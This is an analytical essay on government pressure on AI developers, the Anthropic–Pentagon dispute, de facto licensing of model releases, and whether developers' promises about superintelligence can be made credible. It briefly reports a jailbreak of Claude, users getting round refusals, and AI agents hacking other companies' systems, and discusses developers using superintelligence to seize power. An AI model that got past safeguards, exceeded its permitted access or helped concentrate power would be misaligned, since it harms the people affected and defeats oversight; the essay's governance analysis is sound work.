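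| Latest stage | Government's appeal against the March decision on hold as of August | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

Together, the March and April decisions left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk. The September ruling kept the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in force.

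Lin based her finding of retaliation mainly on timing and on the officials' own words. The Pentagon had tolerated the two prohibitions for years and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance. The record contains no mention of a supply-chain risk before the dispute appeared in newspapers. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and dropped its claim that Anthropic could access models already in use.

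The D.C. Circuit's majority thought Anthropic's influence over future models was enough. As Bot Mutiny explains, Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the judges held that the Pentagon could not be expected to rely on systems "trapped in amber". They did not doubt the company's good intentions, but the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

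That reading could affect safeguards against an AI-enabled coup, such as the rule in Claude's constitution against helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately. If a developer's training can count as manipulation regardless of motive, the Pentagon might treat a model with that safeguard as a supply-chain risk because it might refuse an order. Developers would then have a commercial reason to leave the safeguard out of military versions of their models.

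Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was meant for sabotage and deception and did not reach a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's own words point to different threats.

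Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

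### Control over releases

While the lawsuits continued, the government began to influence which models developers could release. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order instructs national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. Developers can then ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify for a "voluntary" framework, which would give the government access to the model up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observes that it also builds the measuring tools a mandatory system would need.

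Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models, which returned on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the government apparently acted on a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards), without formal tests or an agreed threshold of danger. The article says Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

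The legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls export law a strained fit. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access alone does not count as an export. A Biden administration rule would have covered model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

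On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to trusted organisations that the federal government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice. In August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* had called the framework voluntary "in name only". No law requires a developer to get a licence, meaning permission that an official can withhold, before releasing a model. But developers now know that if they release a model against the government's wishes, the government may force it off the market, so a sensible company will ask first.

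The main objection is that a company can still refuse and sue. Just Security predicts that courts would quickly block any permit system that lacked a basis in statute. But a company might lose its market even if it wins in court. The suspension Lin granted in March took 17 days to obtain, nearly as long as Anthropic's models were unavailable in June, and the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule. When developers are racing each other, the threat of losing a few weeks may be enough to make a company obey.

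"Licensing" fairly describes this system's effect, but the system lacks much of what makes licensing acceptable. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and appeal a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. In June, Amodei proposed a regulator that could block a model only after tests. The administration blocked his company's models that month without such tests or a new law.

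### How far the case carries over to a superintelligence

The government's leverage was largely financial. Anthropic told the district court that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers asked how dealing with the company might affect them, and one partner moved work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model. Anthropic still did not give in. The government pointed out that the company's valuation had since risen, although Lin attributed the company's resilience to her March decision suspending the measures.

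Anthropic had leverage because the government wanted its models. Even Trump's order to stop using them "immediately" gave the Pentagon six months. In April, weeks after the designation, Anthropic was briefing officials on Mythos, and according to press reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began to use it.

Deferring to the government also required choices. The president banned Anthropic's products, one court found the ban unlawful, and another upheld part of it. None of these decisions settled whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. A developer that wanted to obey the government would still have had to decide which part of it to obey. OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract, but it still chose which limits to ask for and how much of the contract to show the public.

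The dispute concerned two uses of models that the Pentagon could replace. If one company had the only superintelligence, its refusal would matter far more, and the government would have a much stronger reason to compel the company or take the system. We can infer little from the dispute about whether the company or the government would win in that situation.

The dispute complicates the claim that the developer controls the system. Anthropic lost control of each copy it delivered to the military's networks, and regained influence only when the Pentagon wanted a new version. If a superintelligence could build its own successor, a government that had one might never need the developer again. Delivery may therefore be the decisive moment for a developer's limits, because afterward the developer can rely only on the contract.

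The case also involved only one administration, whose motive is disputed. If Lin is right that officials wanted to punish a critic, another administration might have bought from OpenAI and left Anthropic alone. But if the D.C. Circuit's majority is right that officials acted only because Anthropic refused the contract term, other developers should expect similar treatment from any defence ministry that insists on its terms.

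## Why a promise about future power is hard to believe

Once the Pentagon had its copy of Claude, Anthropic could rely only on the contract to keep the military within the agreed limits. If a developer promised not to misuse a superintelligence and then built one, the public would likewise have only the promise to rely on. Economists have long studied when such promises deserve belief. Their answer depends less on how sincere people are when they make a promise than on what they will want and be able to do when the time comes to keep it.

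### When a sincere plan stops being the best one

Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can foresee that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will prefer to protect them, so they build there anyway and the government then builds the dams. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses this example to explain time inconsistency, in which the best plan to announce today may not be the best plan to carry out later. People who foresee this will not act on the announcement. Patents raise the same problem. A government wants inventors to expect a monopoly, but once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone can copy it.

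The problem can arise without short-sightedness or greed. The policymakers in Kydland and Prescott's analysis consider the whole future each time they choose, but they have no way to make their successors care how expectations about policy affected decisions that people have already taken. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's goals conflict.

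Even a developer with good intentions could therefore face this problem. Suppose that in 2027 a company promises to hand any superintelligence it builds to an international body, which reassures regulators and helps the company hire. In 2030 the system works, and the company's leaders honestly believe they could cure more diseases in a year than a committee would approve in ten. They already have the benefits of the promise, and now see only disadvantages in keeping it, for the world as well as for themselves. They could break it with a clear conscience, so a regulator who foresaw this in 2027 would have had little reason to be reassured.

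### Giving others power over you

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) shows how a buyer can win by making one of his own choices too expensive. The buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this and can hold out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

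The same method can make a promise believable. Textbooks list being open to lawsuits among the legal privileges of companies. It helps a company borrow money, because lenders know they can sue if they aren't repaid. As Schelling puts it, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Without such a device, both sides can lose. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but has no way to make the kidnapper believe the promise.

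Lenders had reason to doubt a king's promise to repay them. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, recount that James I borrowed almost £100,000 in 1617 for one year at 10% interest. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. A king who wanted to borrow again had a reason to protect his reputation, but North and Weingast argue that this isn't enough when a ruler's survival is at stake, usually in a war, because he then cares little about future loans.

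After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the English Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament could veto spending and audit it afterwards, and the king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Parliament had also removed two kings within living memory, so its threat to remove another was believable. In exchange, Parliament voted enough taxes to relieve the shortage of money that had driven earlier kings to default. Lenders trusted the weakened Crown with far more money, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s.

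Historians dispute parts of this account. According to *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), critics argue that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that interest rates did not improve sharply afterwards. The article itself credits different reforms. *Credible Commitment* finds the argument "compelling but incomplete", because adding people with a veto is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a government's promises believable. These objections weaken the claim that Parliament's new powers explain the cheap loans, but a veto can still protect a promise if the people who hold it want the promise kept.

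### A simple test

Three quantities are enough to show why superintelligence makes this problem harder:

- **G** is what the people who made the promise would gain by breaking it.
- **p** is the chance that somebody detects and punishes the breach.
- **L** is what the same people would then lose.

The promise holds as long as the gain is no larger than the expected loss (G ≤ p × L). The figures in the following table are invented to show how this test works.

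| | Before superintelligence | After superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| G | $10 billion | $2,000 billion |
| p | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| L | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| p × L | $30 billion | $5 billion |
| Does the promise hold? | Yes | No |

G rises because a chief executive who breaks a promise about today's models might win a large contract, whereas one who breaks a promise about a superintelligence might win lasting control of a market or a country. The chance of punishment falls because the system could help hide the breach and the company would need fewer employees who might report it. In this example, even certain punishment would not deter a breach, since a loss of $50 billion is still far below the gain.

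L stays the same in the table, but it might also fall. A fine that would ruin a company today might be trivial to one that earned trillions, and a boycott would not hurt a company that no longer needed customers. But prison would remain a serious loss for a chief executive as long as the police and courts could still enforce the law.

The leaders' own losses matter more here than the company's. If a chief executive gains power while the shareholders pay the fine, the loss L may be close to zero for the person who decides. A guilty conscience can be a real loss too, but outsiders cannot measure it, and leaders may stop feeling it once they have so much power.

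In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) analyse the same problem for states, asking how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They distinguish a "power shift", in which today's penalties become too small to matter, from a "type shift", in which the people in charge are replaced or want different things once they can dominate others. They conclude that a credible commitment is difficult if everyone is certain the United States will gain overwhelming power, but more feasible if its adversaries are unsure. An adversary that doubts the danger will arise needs less reassurance, and may need it only until it can catch up.

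A developer can make a believable promise more easily than a state can, because a government can hold the developer to it. This works only while the government is stronger than the developer and not colluding with it. The developer therefore needs to accept binding terms before the system exists, while it still needs investors, staff and public approval. The terms must also remain enforceable afterwards. A contract signed in 2026 is of little use in 2030 if the developer can by then ignore its only penalty.

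### What a binding device has to change

Money a developer has already spent does not bind it to its promise. If it gives $1 billion to a democracy institute today, the money is gone whether or not the developer later keeps its word, so the gift enters neither G nor L. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state would willingly make such a sacrifice to look restrained until it could strike. A useful device has to change the choice the developer faces when it decides whether to keep its word.

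| Aim | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower G | Several organisations must approve major tasks | They may collude |
| Raise p | Embedded evaluators, records of orders, protection for whistleblowers | The developer may hide the breach |
| Raise L | An outsider holds valuable assets, which the developer forfeits | The assets may become trivial, or the developer may take them back |
| Remove the option | No available system can or will do the forbidden task | A later system may do it |

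To raise L, Patell and Guest suggest escrow, in which an independent party holds property and returns it only if the promise-maker complies. If the deposit is returned on a fixed date, a developer can wait until the day after to break its promise. They therefore suggest placing AI chips indefinitely in a country where the owner has little control. The owner could use the chips remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them after a breach. An owner planning to break its promise would then have to attack the host country and the intended victim at the same time. The deposit would still have to be very large, because a sum that seems enormous now might mean little to the owner of a superintelligence.

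Removing the option would avoid that problem. Schelling observes that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. A developer could try to train its model to refuse any help with seizing power, whoever asks. But Patell and Guest warn that users often get round such refusals, that it is hard to prove that no secret model exists, and that an obedient model could help to build a successor without the restriction. A model could also produce inventions that people later misuse without its help. A restriction that nobody could remove would also be dangerous, because a badly or maliciously chosen one would be just as permanent.

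Several partial devices may work better together than one very large penalty. In the invented example, if outside organisations had to approve the system's major tasks, and only one attempt in a hundred to misuse it succeeded as a result, the expected gain would fall from $2,000 billion to $20 billion. If evaluators also raised the chance of punishment to 0.5, the expected loss would be $25 billion, and the promise would be believable again with L unchanged. With such a large potential gain, however, the approval system would have to be very reliable. If one attempt in twenty succeeded, the expected gain would be $100 billion and the promise would no longer be believable.

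### Promising on a matter that is not yours to decide

A developer can say that governments should decide who commands a superintelligence and still make promises on the subject without contradicting itself, because a party with no authority to decide may still be able to interfere. An election official, for example, has no right to choose the winner, but he controls the ballot boxes, the counting room and the keys to the building. He can therefore promise not to stuff the boxes, to let observers watch the count, and to hand over the keys when a court confirms the result.

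A developer can make a pledge of each kind without claiming to choose the ruler:

- **Restraint pledge:** "None of our leaders will use the system to gain political power."
- **Enabling pledge:** "We will tell the legislature what the system can do and let its inspectors see who uses it."
- **Handover pledge:** "When a law names a body to control the system and a court confirms that the law is valid, we will transfer control."

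A developer's disclaimer of any right to rule gives outsiders a reason to ask for such pledges. Promising not to rule would not cost the company any right it claims to have, so it would have trouble explaining a refusal. The handover pledge fits the disclaimer least well, because naming a recipient is part of deciding who should have power. A developer can reduce that problem by stating a procedure for choosing the recipient instead of naming a government it prefers. Restraint and enabling pledges don't require a recipient, and a developer could make them while lawmakers were still arguing.

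### Amodei's suggested restraints

In the January essay that ranked the actors who might seize power, Amodei wrote that ordinary corporate governance was unlikely to be enough for AI companies. He saw possible value in companies publicly committing, perhaps as part of their governance, not to privately build or stockpile military hardware, let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products for propaganda in their own favour. These were suggestions for companies in general, and the essay did not commit Anthropic to them.

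The promises differ most in how easily outsiders could detect a breach. Factories and weapons leave physical evidence, such as purchases and deliveries, so the chance of detection, p, could be fairly high for the promise about hardware. Large computing jobs leave records too, but mostly inside the company, and "unaccountable" is vague enough that a chief executive who reported to a loyal committee could claim to be accountable. Propaganda is even harder to detect. If a chatbot began describing its maker slightly more favorably, the company might have manipulated it, or the change might be an accident of training.

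Schelling's remedy for behaviour that nobody can observe is to promise something observable instead, even if the line is somewhat arbitrary. A company could state that nobody may use more than 1% of its computing power on a project without approval from two people who do not report to that person, and that an outside evaluator will receive the record. The figure of 1% is only an illustration, and someone could abuse less than that. But an evaluator can tell whether a company has broken a rule about 1%, and would have far more trouble with a rule about "unaccountable ways".

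### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a handover pledge about money, in which an AI company would legally commit to donating a large part of any extreme profits for the benefit of humanity. The share would depend on how large its profits are compared with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Part of the company's profits, as a share of gross world product | Share of that part owed |
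|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The proposal depends on signing early. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. But when it signed, the expected cost in present value would be only about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They argue that American law would permit this because courts judge such decisions by what managers knew when they made them. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later brought him over $5.3 billion but were reasonable pay when the company issued them.

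Signing a windfall clause probably costs a company more now than in 2019, because a company that expects a windfall gives up more by pledging it. Anyone who wants such a clause therefore has a reason not to wait.

*Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* records a 2020 objection by the alignment researcher Jan Leike that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. That figure is too high. Under the scale in the table, the company would owe about $1.7 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion, and it would make no sense to spend more than that to avoid paying. Leike's objection still holds, because $1.7 trillion would pay for a great deal of legal work. In terms of the test, G has grown with the company, but the contract has not changed.

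The damages for a breach might also be smaller than the signatories intended. *The Windfall Clause Has a Remedies Problem*, by a law student, doubts that English courts would award adequate damages, and warns that the courts might strike out the term meant to secure adequate damages because it resembles a penalty. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that companies may try to get around the clause and that taxation might be better overall. They prefer to start with a contract because it needs the agreement of a few companies rather than a political majority, and can send money across borders.

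Like the taxes that Amodei suggests, the clause would share out some of the gains without changing who commands the system.

### Selling the right to sue

An online commenter once proposed that Anthropic let outsiders enforce its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anyone who gave the company $100 billion within a week could sue if it broke or changed the policy within five years. The price was probably a joke at Anthropic's expense, since almost nobody could pay it, but the commenter said even this would be the most heartening commitment yet.

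The idea takes Schelling's remark about lawsuits literally. It can be used to enforce any kind of pledge, and it could raise both p and L. Covering changes as well as breaches matters because a company that can rewrite its policy at any time never has to break it. A cheaper version might sell the right to 1,000 buyers for $10,000 each.

Such a contract would have to specify what a winning plaintiff receives. Otherwise, a buyer who lost no money when the company changed its policy might win the case and collect almost nothing. A court order to stop the breach might be more useful than damages if it came in time. Buyers would also need to find out about a breach, so the right to sue works best alongside evaluators who can inform them.

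### Who holds the promise

A promise to "humanity" is harder to enforce than a bank loan because no particular person can demand that the developer keep it. *Broadcast Contracting* (Geis, 2012) explains that outsiders can sometimes sue over other people's contracts, and that courts hear hundreds of such cases a year. A developer could therefore sign its pledge with a foundation and name a wider group as beneficiaries, though a court might still refuse to let several billion people sue.

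The holder must also be hard to buy off. Schelling notes that a seller could pay the other party to cancel the house buyer's bet. A developer with a superintelligence could likewise offer the foundation a fortune to release it from its pledge. Dividing the right among many holders in different countries makes such a deal harder, provided a majority cannot release the developer on behalf of the rest.

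A government is the obvious party to hold a developer to a pledge of restraint because it has police and courts, but it might agree to ignore a breach in return for a share of the power. The pledge is better protected if the developer makes it to several parties with conflicting interests, such as a legislature, a foreign government and a group of employees, any one of which could take the developer to court.

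### If the government is unaccountable

Keeping a handover pledge could make matters worse if the president who received the superintelligence had stopped obeying the courts. Even in a working democracy, "the government" may mean very few people. Patell and Guest describe how an American president can limit notice of some covert operations to eight congressional leaders, and can renew the restriction, which might keep the rest of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

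The pledge should therefore set conditions that the government must meet, such as a public law, control by more than one branch, and courts that can still enforce their rulings. But if the developer's leaders judge whether the government meets these conditions, they take back the decision they promised to give up, and they would have a strong reason to find the government unfit. Someone else should judge, perhaps a panel that the legislature and several foreign partners appoint before anyone knows which company will succeed.

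If the panel finds the government unfit, the developer keeps the system, but its restraint pledge should still apply, and the system should do only work that would be easy to stop or reverse. This leaves a private company holding something it should not have, but it is safer than giving the system to a dictator.

Schelling's advice to divide a large bargain into small ones also applies. The developer could first give the new body a veto over major tasks, then access to the records, and only later control over training. If the body abused its early powers, the developer would still hold the rest. The English settlement had a similar protection. North and Weingast point out that the Crown had to propose spending and Parliament had to approve it, and that independent courts restrained both, so Parliament did not simply take over the king's old powers.

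### Later managers and competitors

A chief executive's personal promise does not bind a successor, but a contract still binds the company when its leaders change. A rule in the company's charter also binds later leaders, though a later board and the shareholders may be able to amend it. A pledge meant to last should therefore give outsiders a claim, not only record the present leaders' intentions.

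Long-term contracts about AI also have to cover outcomes that the parties cannot list in advance. *Stable Agreements*, which examines how agreements made before advanced AI could survive its arrival, observes that this makes it hard to assign rights and duties. A contract from 2026 that limits what "employees" may do with "models" might not cover a company in 2032 whose AI systems do most of the work. The parties could instead describe the forbidden result, such as one person commanding the system alone, and name an independent arbitrator to apply the ban to new cases. This would make the contract more flexible but somewhat less clear, and the developer's lawyers would surely exploit any vagueness.

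Competition is another reason a developer might break its promises. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement, because shareholders may press them to cut corners. A developer that believes a rival is about to win is much like a king at war, who cares little about whether he can borrow later. Competition is a serious reason to doubt a promise to slow down, because a company that slows down can lose its lead. It is a weaker reason to doubt a promise not to stockpile weapons or let one person command the system, because a company can keep that promise and still build its next model just as fast.

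Enabling pledges can hurt the developer more, since disclosure may help rivals. The developer could show sensitive details to inspectors in confidence and publish only their findings. It could also sign a pledge that takes effect once its main competitors have signed the same terms. It should avoid a clause that releases it from the pledge whenever its own managers think competition requires this, because they are most likely to think so when the system is nearly finished and the promise matters most.

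## How earlier promises by AI developers have fared

AI developers have made public promises about advanced AI since at least 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic have withdrawn or rewritten several of their best-known promises, usually because of competition. They have also kept a few, including one that led to Anthropic losing its Pentagon contracts. Most of these promises concerned safety or money rather than who would command a superintelligence, but they are still the best evidence of how well developers might keep a new pledge about power.

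### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would be set in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

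OpenAI's Charter promises that the company will stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and will start assisting it. Few other promises by a developer come as close to a pledge about power, since OpenAI would be giving up its own chance to control the first AGI. But only OpenAI's board could have insisted that the company keep the promise, and OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and how likely it was to succeed.

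OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. Someone who trusts Anthropic, which was ahead on many tests in November 2026, and expects AGI within two years could argue that OpenAI should already have stopped competing. OpenAI could reply that several companies are roughly level, so no other company is clearly about to reach AGI first. The wording allows both readings, so OpenAI can keep competing indefinitely without anyone being able to show that it broke its promise.

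### Investors' returns and the nonprofit's control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it set up a company in 2019 to raise money, it promised that the nonprofit would control the company and that the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, for the benefit of humanity. This pledge to hand over money was much like the Windfall Clause.

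In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would give up control of the company. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's board. One of the conditions the attorneys general obtained lets the nonprofit's safety committee halt the release of a model.

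OpenAI later dropped its cap on investors' returns. Altman said the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. The nonprofit instead received about a quarter of the company's shares, which may well be worth more than the old arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful. But if OpenAI becomes so profitable that investors would have reached the cap, the nonprofit will get about a quarter of each further dollar rather than all of it. The public therefore loses most from the change in the situation OpenAI designed the cap for.

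### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", spread over the four years.

OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it held in mid-2023, but outsiders could not check this because the company did not publish how much computing power it had or who was using it. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because that fifth would be only 2% of OpenAI's total once the total had grown tenfold.

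Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that was meant to use the promised computing power. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it, but he did not publish figures showing how much computing power the team had received. OpenAI could in theory still devote the promised amount to alignment by July 2027.

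### Did OpenAI close its Preparedness team?

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks. The safety framework the company published that December described the team's central role but did not commit OpenAI to keeping the team for any length of time.

The leadership of OpenAI's Preparedness team has changed often. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI had moved the team's founder, Aleksander Mądry, to another research role within about a year. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024 and had stepped down by April 2025. A later head, Dylan Scandinaro, no longer held the post by August 2026.

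That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in late July and made senior staff in separate teams responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) repeated the story and then corrected it. OpenAI told Engadget that the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to the company's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget understood that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head of the team.

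The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts Preparedness as the third safety group that OpenAI has taken apart, after superalignment and AGI readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. The third case is doubtful because OpenAI denies disbanding the team. But the two accounts differ less than they seem to, because in both, specialists in separate fields do the work without a head of preparedness over them. Whether that counts as disbanding the team depends partly on how the word is defined, and OpenAI had never said what keeping the team would require. A better test would be whether the company still runs the evaluations in its framework before each release, and whether anyone can stop a release that fails them.

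### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels and listed protections for each. Anthropic pledged to temporarily stop training more powerful models if capabilities grew faster than it could put the protections in place. Such a pause could have let competitors overtake it. The board could amend the policy, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

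Some requirements were precise enough that small failures were noticeable. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. Anthropic could also amend the policy to loosen it before it became a burden. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

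The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take on its own from those it recommends for the industry. TIME reported that the company would still consider delaying development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

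Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest protections alone. It also argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

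Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that he saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm. Harsher critics say that Anthropic kept the pledge while it was easy to keep and dropped it when it might have applied.

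Kaplan's argument is a decent reason not to pause alone in 2026, but it would have been just as good a reason in 2023, when Anthropic already had strong competitors. The company can fairly say that it had hoped rivals and legislators would follow its example, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own frameworks. But a developer whose promise depends on others following should say so at the start. OpenAI stated such a condition in April 2025, when it added to its framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is more honest but less reassuring, because it lets OpenAI relax its requirements just when the race is most dangerous.

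Version 3 came out on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei the Pentagon's ultimatum. Two days later Anthropic refused to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, at a possible cost of billions of dollars. The same leaders dropped one promise that was hard to keep and kept another in a single week. One difference is that refusing the Pentagon did not stop Anthropic from training its next model.

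### The 2023 White House commitments

The individual cases all come from two companies. There is one broader systematic study, which covers the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. The companies made eight commitments, including to test their models, protect the weights from theft, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and the administration created no way to monitor them.

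In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole group settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator.

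The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Scores also differed widely between individual promises, including the ones that bear most directly on who controls a powerful model.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
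|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Test the model for dangers inside the company | 7 |
| Limit access to the weights to staff who need it | 3 or 4 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 or 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The uncertain entries arise because the paper scores Palantir inconsistently. In their text, Wang and colleagues give the company zero for protecting its model weights, but in their detailed scores they give it 100%. This also explains why they report the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another. On either figure, that promise had the weakest evidence.

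Every company reported its models' capabilities, which help sell its products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had kept their promise to share private information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. A government would need such information to decide anything about a superintelligence.

The scores measure disclosure, so they can understate or overstate what a company does. A company may protect its weights very well and say nothing, since describing the protections could help a thief. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on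 its platforms hides some abuse. Some points required no action. Fourteen companies scored full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, although half of the sixteen assessed made no models that produced either.

The study also cannot show what effect the promises had. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without signing anything, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first signatories' business practices better. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent, but it covers safety practices in general, so it cannot show whether compliance with the 2023 promises rose or fell after 2024.

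### The Accord on Super Intelligence

AI companies made their next large set of promises to a president on 29 September 2026, when six of them signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) names Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among the executives at the White House that day. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

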